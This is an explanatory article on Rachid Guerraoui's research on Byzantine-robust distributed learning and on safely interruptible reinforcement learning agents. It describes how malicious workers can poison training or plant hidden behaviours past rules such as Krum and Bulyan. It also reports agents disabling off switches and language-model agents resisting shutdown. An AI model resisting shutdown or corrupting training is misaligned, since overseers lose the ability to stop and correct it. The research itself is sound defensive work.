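# Rachid Guerraoui on safe interruptibility and robustness in distributed learning

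## From unreliable computers to unreliable learning systems

Rachid Guerraoui is a professor of computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He studies distributed computing, or how several computers can carry out one task together when some of them may fail. Since 2017 he and a changing group of students and postdocs have applied a question from that field to machine learning, asking what a system can still guarantee when some of its parts misbehave. Their work covers learning agents that people interrupt, models that many machines train together, and the security of very large models. He also speaks about AI in public. Avis d'experts' *Rachid Guerraoui*, a list of his appearances in the Swiss media, includes one from February 2017 on whether people should fear AI.

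Guerraoui received his doctorate from the University of Orsay, near Paris, in 1992. He worked at the French atomic energy commission's centre in Saclay and lectured at EPFL, then spent 1998–1999 at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto. According to Academia Europaea's *Rachid Guerraoui*, he has been a professor at EPFL since 1999, with a year at MIT in 2005–2006. He directs EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, which has 10 to 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, made him a fellow in 2012. He won a senior grant from the European Research Council in 2014 for a project on "adversary-oriented computing", and the senior Dahl-Nygaard Prize, a software engineering award, in 2024. In April 2025, ACM (2025) named him the first recipient of its Luiz André Barroso Award, for his work on distributed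 computing and for promoting computer science in Africa.

Guerraoui held a one-year visiting chair at the Collège de France in Paris in 2018–2019. He gave his inaugural lecture on 25 October 2018, under a title that translates as "Distributed algorithms: in search of lost universality". The title refers to the universality of a machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which could compute anything computable. The classical theory of computing grew from that idea, and it assumes that the machine works. In *Informatique et sciences numériques*, his summary of the year, Guerraoui (2022) called this assumption unreasonable for a whole set of machines. A network was supposed to act as a very fast computer that could not be destroyed, but only some algorithms run both robustly and efficiently on one. Researchers in the field look for the conditions under which the rest become possible again. In the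 press file for the chair, Collège de France's *Algorithmes* (2018), he used machine learning as his example of the conflict between robustness and efficiency. Several machines each learn from part of the data and the system averages their results, so a single machine that returns wild values makes the whole result useless.

### The Byzantine generals problem

The standard way to think about such a machine dates from around 1980. Engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a faulty one, since the two good processors would outvote it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that this fails if the faulty processor sends different information to the other two. Two years later the same three researchers recast the problem as a story. Lamport later explained that he had learned how a story could draw attention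 to a problem from a puzzle about dining philosophers, which he thought had received more attention than it deserved.

In the version that Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) told in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. Anyone, the commander included, may be a traitor and may do anything at all. A solution must meet two conditions:

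- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 again receives an order to attack and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

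Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants hold the same three values, so they make the same choice, even if it is only the default of retreating. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. The bound also holds for approximate agreement, but unforgeable signatures remove it because they prevent a traitor from misreporting what someone else wrote.

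The word "Byzantine" now describes any participant, whether a machine, a user or an operator, that may behave arbitrarily, including in the most harmful way. Ordinary faults can cause such behaviour without any malice. For example, a failing component can put a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. A designer who assumes a particular type of fault, such as that a broken computer falls silent but never answers wrongly, can build a system that needs less time and fewer messages, but it works only as long as the assumption holds. A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers crashes, bugs and intruders without anyone having to list them first, but it requires a lot of time and many messages. Lamport and colleagues thought this was justified where a system needs extremely high reliability, and accepted that the only way to reduce the time and messages is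 to make assumptions about the type of failure.

Guerraoui has spent much of his career on protocols for agreement of this kind. He told ACM that their purpose is to copy the state of a computation onto many machines while giving users the illusion of one immortal machine, and that they are "notoriously hard to design and implement". He still works on them, now with AI as a tool. ICTjournal's *A l’EPFL, un agent IA fait progresser l’informatique distribuée* (2026) describes A-greement, a protocol from a team he co-directs that lets machines agree even when some of them break down. It is the first such protocol to be both designed and implemented by an agent built on a large language model. Compared with the best competing protocol, it cut average delay by 12.2% when half the requests were writes and by 33.3% when most were reads, and it did about as well when all were reads. To verify the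 agent's work, the team injected faults, checked the protocol formally in the proof language Lean and had human experts review it.

### Training a model on many machines

A machine-learning model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to compute answers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are on some data. The gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter, gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Computing it on all the data at every step would be slow, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, estimates it from a small random sample.

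Large models and large datasets outgrow one machine. As early as 2012 Google was reportedly using 16,000 processors to train an image classifier, an example that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) cite in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The arrangement they analyse has one server and *n* workers, and training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server sends the current parameters, *x*ₜ, to every worker. Each worker draws a sample from its own share of the data, estimates the gradient at *x*ₜ and sends back the resulting vector, *V*ᵢ. The server combines the *n* vectors into one with an aggregation rule, *F*, and takes a step:

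*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − γₜ · *F*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ)

Here γₜ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The next round starts from *x*ₜ₊₁.

The usual choice of *F* is the plain average, which works well when every worker is honest. Honest estimates scatter around the true gradient because each worker saw a different sample, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. But a single vector can shift the average by any amount. EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* (2025) gives an example with thermometers: three sensors record 6, 7 and 9 degrees, and a fourth records −20. The average is 0.5 degrees, which is far from all four readings.

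Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays and skewed local datasets as causes of such vectors, alongside deliberate attempts to compromise the system. For their proofs they nevertheless assume a very capable opponent, with up to *f* Byzantine workers that know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' vectors, and can coordinate with one another.

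The older agreement protocols are poorly suited to this problem. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of using them. The machines could agree on a sample of data and then each do the full computation on it, but this defeats the purpose of sharing the work. Or they could agree on an update that one machine proposes, but the others would have no way to check that it came from a correct computation on real data. The generals' solution has the same gap, since it ensures that every working processor uses the same input but not that the input is meaningful. In distributed training, honest workers also routinely disagree, so disagreement alone does not expose a faulty one. The problem therefore becomes how to choose *F* rather than how to reach agreement.

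This model still assumes that the server can be trusted. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues later dropped that assumption in *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*. Which machines can be trusted is a practical question in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or other holders of data train a shared model without moving their raw data.

### Learning by trial and error

The workers above learn from existing data, whereas a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. A self-driving car might get a positive reward for arriving quickly and a negative one for coming too close to the car ahead. The agent has to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. This is harder than taking the largest immediate reward,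 because each action also determines which states come next.

A common method keeps a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work mainly with the best-known way of filling in the table, Q-learning. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *x*, receives reward *r* and lands in state *y*. It then changes one entry and leaves the others alone:

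new *Q*(*x*, *a*) = (1 − α) · *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α · (*r* + γ · max *Q*(*y*, *a*′))

The maximum runs over all actions *a*′ available in *y*. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action it knows of in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and is unrelated to the step length γₜ in the training formula. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best Q-value in the new state is 20, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, then the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 and the entry rises from 10 to 11.

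The maximum matters a good deal for interruptions because it makes the update use the best action in *y* according to the table, whatever the agent actually does there.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle early on mediocre actions and never find better ones. So with some probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the best one it knows. The designer lets ε shrink towards zero so that the agent ends up using what it has learned. But ε must shrink slowly, because most proofs that the Q-values become correct require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

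All of this is more complicated when several agents share an environment. The result of one car's braking depends on what the car behind it does, and both cars are still learning.

### Two papers in 2017, and the people who continued the work

Both lines of work began in the spring of 2017, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, then Guerraoui's doctoral student, worked on both. In March, he and Guerraoui, with Peva Blanchard and Julien Stainer, released the paper on Byzantine workers, which introduced an aggregation rule called Krum. In April, he and Guerraoui, with Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer, released the paper on agents that people can interrupt. A footnote in the April paper connects it to the earlier research on unreliable computers. In it, El Mhamdi and colleagues call a human operator Byzantine if the operator's behaviour can be arbitrarily bad, and describe a safely interruptible agent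 as one that can learn despite constant interruption "in the worst possible manner". The two papers share a goal, a guarantee against the worst case, more than a technique. The first is about combining vectors, and the second is about what an agent's updates depend on.

Most of the later work has been on training. El Mhamdi defended his thesis on robust distributed learning in March 2020. Rouault (2022), in *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for defences that need little computation and are easy to implement, and built many of the known aggregation rules into PyTorch and TensorFlow, both widely used machine-learning frameworks. EPFL's *Rachid Guerraoui* lists three more doctorates from this group, all in 2025: Sadegh Farhadkhani, Youssef Allouah and John Stephan. Lê Nguyên Hoang, who co-wrote the paper that does without a trusted server, also wrote a popular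 book on AI with Guerraoui, *Turing à la plage* (2020).

Guerraoui and two postdocs, Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot, surveyed the field in *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer* (2023). They note that solutions had multiplied without a common structure, and compare methods on three measures: the breakdown point, or the share of Byzantine participants at which a method fails; robustness, or how good a model it still delivers below that share; and gradient complexity, or how many gradients the participants must compute to produce that model. In April 2024 they published a textbook, *Robust Machine Learning: Distributed Methods for Safe AI*. Over six chapters and 170 pages, they explain the basics of machine learning, define robustness for distributed training, and construct algorithms that provably have it. They consider hardware and software bugs, an attacker who controls some of the machines,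 and data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful examples in the training data.

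## Learning agents that people can interrupt

A reinforcement learning agent goes on learning while people use its stop button, and it may learn to keep them from using it. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns no reward. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers chose the right rewards, because the interruptions changed the task.

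Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, at Oxford, proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. In their scheme, a rule determines when to call for an interruption, for instance when someone presses the button. If the agent obeys the call, a substitute policy takes over, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. The agent obeys with probability θ. If it always obeyed, and people always stopped it at the same place, it would never find out what lies beyond. So θ starts below 1, which leaves room for exploration, and rises towards 1 over time.

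They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if interruptions stopped. More precisely, for every calling rule and every substitute policy, there must be some schedule of θ, rising to 1, under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal in the long run.

Q-learning meets this definition as long as the agent keeps exploring, because the maximum in its update does not depend on what the agent does next. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, does not meet it, because its update uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect the estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved this with a small example. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move on and earn 1, passing through a state where an interruption can force it into a move that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving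 on is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. Once θ reaches 0.5, moving on is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of the task stays where it is. Sarsa can meet the definition if, during an interruption, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

### Two cars on a narrow road

This definition compares what an agent learns with the optimal policy. When several agents learn together, the optimal policy for each depends on what the others do. Many multi-agent algorithms are not guaranteed to reach even a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore needed a definition that did not depend on optimality.

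They explain the danger with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The rewards favour speed and penalise tailgating, so without interruptions both cars learn to go fast and keep their distance. But suppose Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that he doesn't dare. Braking slows both cars, and Bob's car loses more reward from this than from tailgating, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them, even if snow falls and he needs to slow down.

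When Adam interrupts the other car, Bob's car learns from it, even though Bob never interrupts his own. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent therefore does not solve the problem. Adam could also brake maliciously to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit, and the same remedy would apply.

### What the 2017 definition requires

El Mhamdi and colleagues call their version dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires an exploration condition and an update condition to hold for every rule that triggers interruptions and every policy imposed during them.

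- **Exploration:** some schedule of θ rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
- **Updates:** the chance that an agent's table changes in a particular way does not depend on θ, once the current tables, state and action are fixed.

In symbols, with *Q*ₜ standing for the tables of all the agents at time *t*, the update condition is:

*P*(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, θ) = *P*(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

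Their Theorem 1 shows that the exploration condition can hold even when the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. It holds if agents explore with probability ε = *c*/log *t* and obey interruptions with probability θ = 1 − *c*′/log *t*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. Both probabilities change so slowly that the small chances of trying any given action add up without limit.

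Theorem 2 covers agents that see everyone's actions and keep a Q-value for each combination of them. These agents are safely interruptible if their update rule is neutral, meaning that neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on θ once the state, the joint action and the tables are fixed. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof uses the fact that interruptions change only which actions the agents take. Given the state and the joint action, the reward and the next state are the same whether a person or a program chose the action. Bob's car would keep separate entries for "Adam's car brakes" and "Adam's car drives on". Adam's habits would affect how often Bob's car updates each entry, but not the values it uses in the update.

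Such tables grow quickly, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. Another problem arises when agents choose actions by predicting one another's strategies, because the predictions depend on interruptions even if the Q-values do not. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest extending the update condition to everything a policy depends on.

### Agents that see only their own actions

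Many practical systems use independent learners, which keep values only for their own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Theorem 3 shows that these agents fail, even with Q-learning. The proof uses a single-state game in which agents *a* and *b* each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force *a* to play 0 and *b* to play 1.

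Suppose *b*'s table gives action 1 the higher value. Then *b* plays 0 only if it is not interrupted (probability 1 − θ) and it explores and picks 0 (probability ε/2). So *a*'s action 0 is rewarded with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.2, that is 0.10 without interruptions and 0.01 at θ = 0.9. Agent *a* cannot detect that an operator caused the difference, and the difference affects its update.

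Here *a* would prefer action 1 with or without interruptions. But if *b*'s table favours 0, the interruptions reverse *a*'s preference. Its action 0 is rewarded with probability 0.90 when nobody interrupts and 0.09 at θ = 0.9, so *a* learns to match the operator instead of *b*.

Theorem 4 gives a remedy in which every agent receives a signal at the end of each step showing whether an interruption affected any of them, and all the agents discard the steps in which one did. In the steps that remain, *b* always followed its own policy, so the probability in the first case returns to 0.10. However, discarding steps leaves the agents with less data to learn from. If the operator interrupts each of the two agents independently in 90% of steps, only 1% of the steps remain, and the share shrinks further as θ rises.

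Discarding interrupted experience can bias learning if the interruption depends on where an action led. A forum post that both research teams cite, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives an example. One action is worth γ/2 and another γ/3, where γ is the discount factor. The poorer action sometimes leads to a bad state. If people interrupt whenever the agent reaches that state, and the system deletes the whole episode, the remaining records contain only that action's good outcomes. The action then appears to be worth 2γ/3, so the agent prefers it and reaches the bad state more often. Theorem 4 avoids this bias because, in its model, interruptions are decided from the current state before the agent acts, and only the interrupted step is discarded. The guarantee would no longer hold if an engineer also deleted the seconds before a driver grabbed the wheel.

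### How far the guarantee reaches

The 2017 paper, which El Mhamdi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, contains no experiments. Its agents keep finite tables and observe the full state of the world, and the independent learners also need a reliable interruption signal. One NeurIPS reviewer called the paper a solid theoretical investigation. Another objected to the "very limited setting" and thought that discarding every interrupted step was "overly strong". A third pointed out that cars of different brands might not exchange signals, and suspected that the proof behind Theorem 4 was missing a condition. The released proof splits the probability in a way that makes the step the reviewer questioned valid.

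The same reviewer asked whether the new definition implies the old one. It does not, because an agent that explored forever but never updated its table would satisfy both conditions of the new definition and learn nothing. The definition protects learning from interruptions, but how well the agent learns depends on the algorithm.

It also protects only individual updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can make agents visit some states and actions more often than others, and so favour one equilibrium over another. The matching game has two good outcomes, both agents playing 0 and both playing 1. Suppose the agents see each other's actions, their estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. If an operator forces both to play 0 ten times, the estimate for that outcome reaches 0.65, while a single visit to the other outcome raises its estimate only to 0.10.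 The agents will now play 0, even though every update was correct. Similarly, an operator's habits could still influence which of several stable driving patterns the cars adopt.

The proven schedule for θ is also slow. θ is the chance that an agent obeys a stop command, so 1 − θ is the share of stop commands it ignores. With θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, that share is still about 7% at step one million, and reaching 1% would take more than 10⁴³ steps. Choosing a smaller constant, *c*′ = 0.1, lowers the share at step one million to 0.7%, but each agent then has a tenth as much chance to explore under constant interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues say they built the schedule for the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt everyone all the time, and that practical systems could use a faster one. That is plausible, but they do not prove how much faster it could be.

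Theorem 1 also gives a schedule based on *n*, the number of visits to a state. For *m* agents, it sets both ε and 1 − θ proportional to 1 divided by the *m*-th root of *n*. The proof for this schedule contains an error. It requires the chance of a given exploratory action to shrink like 1/*n*, but the stated rates make it shrink like 1/*n*², so the chances add up to a finite total. Using the 2*m*-th root instead would repair the argument and match Orseau and Armstrong's result for one agent. But ε and 1 − θ would then shrink slowly. After a million visits to a state, each of two agents would still ignore about 3% of commands, and each of ten agents about half. The error does not affect the logarithmic schedule.

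El Mhamdi and colleagues named neural networks as the natural next step, since most practical agents use them instead of tables. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network can change the estimates for many states at once. The network may also overfit the states into which interruptions push the agent. They suggested training more often on experiences collected long after the last interruption. No later work appears to have extended their definition to networks.

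### When the agent's perception is wrong

The work so far assumes that the agent perceives the world correctly and that people can interrupt it anywhere. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), a preprint that Guerraoui co-wrote, drops both assumptions. It adds an adversary who falsifies what the agent perceives. This adversary can also represent sensor errors and software bugs.

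In their example, an operator can interrupt the agent only in state *y*, where the best action is *a*. In another state, *z*, action *a* gives a reward of −30 and leaves the agent in *z*, while action *b* gives a reward of 16 and returns it to *y*. An agent that observes its state correctly takes *b* in *z*. If the adversary makes *z* look like *y*, an agent that always takes the action that looks best will keep choosing *a* and losing reward in a state where the operator can't interrupt it. An agent that chose between the two actions at random in a fifth of its steps would pick *b* one time in ten, so it would leave *z* after about ten steps on average.

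So the usual practice of letting ε shrink to zero becomes dangerous, and the agent has to keep some randomness permanently. It will therefore sometimes take a worse action even when there is no adversary. Åslund and colleagues describe a self-driving car that receives false traffic reports, which steer it off the main roads and into an ambush on a forest track. A car that sometimes picks another route is harder to ambush, but it takes the fastest route less often. The agent should also spread its randomness over many actions, since an adversary who knows that the car chooses between two routes can prepare for both.

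Some actions, such as driving off a cliff, should never be part of the random choice. One of the preprint's designs ranks actions by their Q-values and gives the lowest-ranked ones a probability that falls to zero. This requires the designer to know how many actions could be unsafe. More seriously, the proof holds only until the adversary interferes, because once *z* looks like *y*, the disastrous action ranks highest.

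Permanent randomness allows θ to rise faster. If every action always keeps some probability, θ can rise as 1 − *c*′/*n*, where *n* counts how often the agent has made a given observation. After a million such observations, the agent would ignore fewer than one command in a million, compared with up to one in a thousand under Orseau and Armstrong's square-root schedule. But a designer cannot combine this faster schedule with a complete ban on unsafe actions, because it requires every action to have a nonzero probability.

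### Does AI always avoid human intervention?

When the group presented the 2017 paper, EPFL publicised it with Anne-Muriel Brouet's article *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017), which quotes Guerraoui as saying that "AI will always seek to avoid human intervention" and create a situation in which nobody can stop it. The paper contradicts "always", because it proves that a single agent that explores enough and learns by a neutral rule such as Q-learning satisfies dynamic safe interruptibility. It also cites Orseau and Armstrong's earlier result that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong had also shown that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act well in any computable deterministic world, can be safely interruptible. Guerraoui also says in the article that the challenge is to keep an interruption from changing what the robot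 learns, which is closer to the mathematics.

Later experiments also show that whether an agent learns to resist interruption depends on its algorithm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, includes one in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off switch. Langlois and Everitt trained several algorithms there for *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). The Q-learning agent left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa and with an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy that earns the most reward, disabled it. Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning with tables ignores any modification of its actions, provided it keeps visiting every state and action. This can be a disadvantage. In another test world, the Q-learning agent drank whisky because it ignored that the whisky would make its later moves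 erratic. Guerraoui's warning applies to agents that count interruptions as part of the task, but not to learning agents in general.

His co-author Alexandre Maurer also made a broad claim in the article, telling Brouet that the method works however complicated the system and whatever the type of interruption, even with the Terminator. But the theorems cover only finite tables, and discarding fails for some types of interruption. Another co-author, El Mhamdi, was more careful. He said learning of this kind works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but could not run the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion without human supervision. He suggested training in a simulation first and then letting the real vehicle explore very little.

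None of these proofs covers agents built on language models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews tests in which some of these agents often resisted shutdown, but most showed little resistance. Clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven newer models, and one reason agents gave for not complying was that they put the task first.

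## Combining updates when some participants lie

The false thermometer reading spoiled an average, but a Byzantine worker can set the average to any value it chooses. If four honest workers send 6, 7, 8 and 10, a fifth can make the average exactly 100 by sending 469. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same trick works on any weighted sum of vectors. A Byzantine worker with access to the other vectors can cancel their contribution and substitute its own choice. Giving that worker less weight does not help, because it can send a larger vector.

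The server could instead choose the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. Suppose the honest workers send 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. One Byzantine worker sends −1,000, which brings the average of the six numbers to −160, and a second sends −160, which leaves the average unchanged. The average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks −160.

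### Krum

Krum, the group's 2017 rule, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It avoids this trap by ignoring distant vectors. With *n* vectors, up to *f* of them Byzantine, and *n* greater than 2*f* + 2, it gives each vector a score:

*s*(*i*) = sum of ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 vectors *V*ⱼ nearest to *V*ᵢ

The server then uses the vector with the lowest score. If the honest workers send 6, 7, 8 and 10 and a Byzantine worker sends −20, then *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, so each score covers two neighbours.

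| Value sent | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 and 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 7 | 6 and 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 8 | 7 and 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 10 | 8 and 7 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| −20 | 6 and 7 | 676 + 729 = 1,405 |

Krum picks 7. The average of all five values is 2.2, and the average of the four honest ones is 7.75. A variant called MultiKrum averages the *m* vectors with the best scores, and with *m* = 4 it gives the honest average, 7.75.

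The proof depends on how many neighbours Krum counts. Each honest vector has *n* − *f* − 1 other honest vectors around it, one more than Krum counts. So if a Byzantine vector is among an honest vector's neighbours, at least one other honest vector is at least as far away as the Byzantine one. Krum can still select a Byzantine vector, but only if that vector scores at least as well as every honest one, and at least one of its neighbours must be honest. Together these facts limit how far the selected vector can be from the true gradient.

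The guarantee is fairly weak. Krum's output points, on average, in a direction that reduces the loss, but only when the gradient is long compared with the typical error in a single worker's estimate. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the formula in the proof requires a gradient about 9.5 times as long as that error. Gradients shrink as a model improves, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat relative to the noise. Larger samples help, since using 100 times as many examples cuts the error to a tenth.

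In experiments presented at NeurIPS, Blanchard and colleagues had 20 workers train a small neural network to recognise spam, each using three emails per round. Without Byzantine workers, averaging learned faster than Krum. When 33% of the workers sent random vectors, averaging failed completely, while Krum did as well as it had without them. In a harsher test, 45% of the workers computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset and sent a large vector in the opposite direction. When each honest worker used 20 emails per round, Krum was as accurate under this attack as averaging was with no attack. MultiKrum with 33% Byzantine workers also matched averaging with none.

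A NeurIPS reviewer objected that Krum performed much worse than averaging when nobody misbehaved and became useful only once a third of the workers were Byzantine, which seemed an extremely high rate to the reviewer. The reviewer also objected that the datasets, with 4,601 examples for spam and 60,000 for handwritten digits, were small enough for a single workstation to handle. The criticism of the datasets was fair, but the failure rate matters less when someone is attacking on purpose, because one worker is enough to ruin an average.

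### One wrong coordinate in a million

In 2018, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault found a weakness in Krum and similar rules. These rules measure the distance between whole vectors, and in a large model that distance sums small differences over a huge number of coordinates. A Byzantine worker can match the honest workers on almost every coordinate and put all the deviation the rule allows into a single one.

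Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest estimates are typically off by 0.01 in each coordinate. Two honest vectors are then about 14 apart. A Byzantine worker could average the honest vectors to get a very accurate gradient, then add slightly less than 10 to one coordinate. Its vector would be no farther from the honest ones than they are from one another, so Krum could choose it, even though the error in that coordinate would be almost 1,000 times the usual size. This leeway grows with the square root of the number of parameters, *d*. Training still converges, but the attacker can steer it towards a useless model. The attack worked well on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

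The group's remedy was a procedure called Bulyan, which El Mhamdi described in the lecture *Robust Distributed Learning* as having two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the vector it selects into a pool, so that every vector in the pool is reasonable overall. It then takes the pool's median in each coordinate. If most of the pool is honest, the median cannot leave the range of the honest values. This divides the attacker's leeway by about √*d*, so in the example the shift of nearly 10 shrinks to about 0.01, an ordinary error.

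Bulyan needs more honest participants than Krum, because the pool must still have an honest majority after the repeated selections. It requires *n* to exceed 4*f*, so with 20 workers it can tolerate only four Byzantine ones, while Krum can tolerate eight. The original version also wasted much of the honest workers' effort. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) proposed multi-Bulyan, which combines Bulyan with MultiKrum to use more of the vectors. They proved that its speed relative to averaging equals the fraction of workers that are honest, which is 80% when 4 of 20 are Byzantine.

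### Hiding in the noise

Small errors can add up if they always point the same way. Baruch and colleagues (2019) had Byzantine workers shift every coordinate of their updates by a modest multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation. These updates can look more typical than some honest ones, and both Krum and Bulyan accepted enough of them to damage the model or add a hidden behaviour to it.

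El Mhamdi disputed this. He tested a version of the attack with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations and found that Bulyan was as accurate as it was without the attack. He also suggested that stopping training early would be enough, since the attack matters most near convergence. However, he said in the same lecture that experiments can prove that a method is vulnerable but never that it is resilient. By that standard, his result does not refute the tests in which the attack succeeded.

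Xie and colleagues (2019) broke Krum and the coordinate-by-coordinate median in a different way, by making the server step in the wrong direction. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and five honest estimates are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Two Byzantine workers both send −0.1. With *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, Krum scores each value against its three nearest neighbours. The two false values are identical, so the distance between them is zero and each scores 2.02. The best honest score is 5.62, so Krum picks −0.1. The median of the seven numbers is also −0.1. The server then moves slightly uphill, and this may happen in every round.

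This example does not contradict Krum's theorem, because the honest estimates scatter by far more than the length of the gradient, which violates the theorem's condition. But it shows how much that condition matters, and small samples often violate it in practice.

The group addressed this with momentum in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020). Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest one. Momentum is a standard way to speed up training, and the server usually applies it after combining the vectors. The order makes no difference with plain averaging, but it matters with a rule such as Krum, because averaging at the workers reduces the noise before the server chooses among the vectors.

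Suppose each worker keeps 99% of its old average and adds 1% of its new gradient. If the true gradient stays the same and the errors are independent, the scatter falls about 14-fold. The honest values in the example would lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, and Krum would pick one of them. The attackers could move closer to the honest values, but they would then do less harm. In reality the true gradient changes during training, so giving more weight to old gradients also makes the average more out of date.

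Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, also at EPFL, proposed momentum in parallel work. They proved that attackers who coordinate over many rounds can defeat rules that consider each round in isolation. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, note that when gradients are noisy, a server must track which participant sent each update to reach the lowest possible error.

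### When honest participants disagree

Momentum reduces the noise from small samples, but it can't remove real differences between participants' data. A children's hospital and a cardiac clinic would send different gradients even if each used all its records. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) showed that existing rules can fail on such data even when everyone is honest. It also introduced the mimic attack, in which Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's gradients and so give that worker's data too much influence. No filter can identify the attackers from their vectors alone, because they send the same vectors as an honest worker.

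Researchers measure how well a rule copes with such differences by its robustness coefficient. Any group of *n* − *f* vectors might be the honest one, so the definition covers every such group. For each group, it divides the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average by the group's spread, which is the average squared distance of its members from that average. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible vectors and groups. A coefficient of 2, for example, means that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is never more than twice the spread of the honest vectors.

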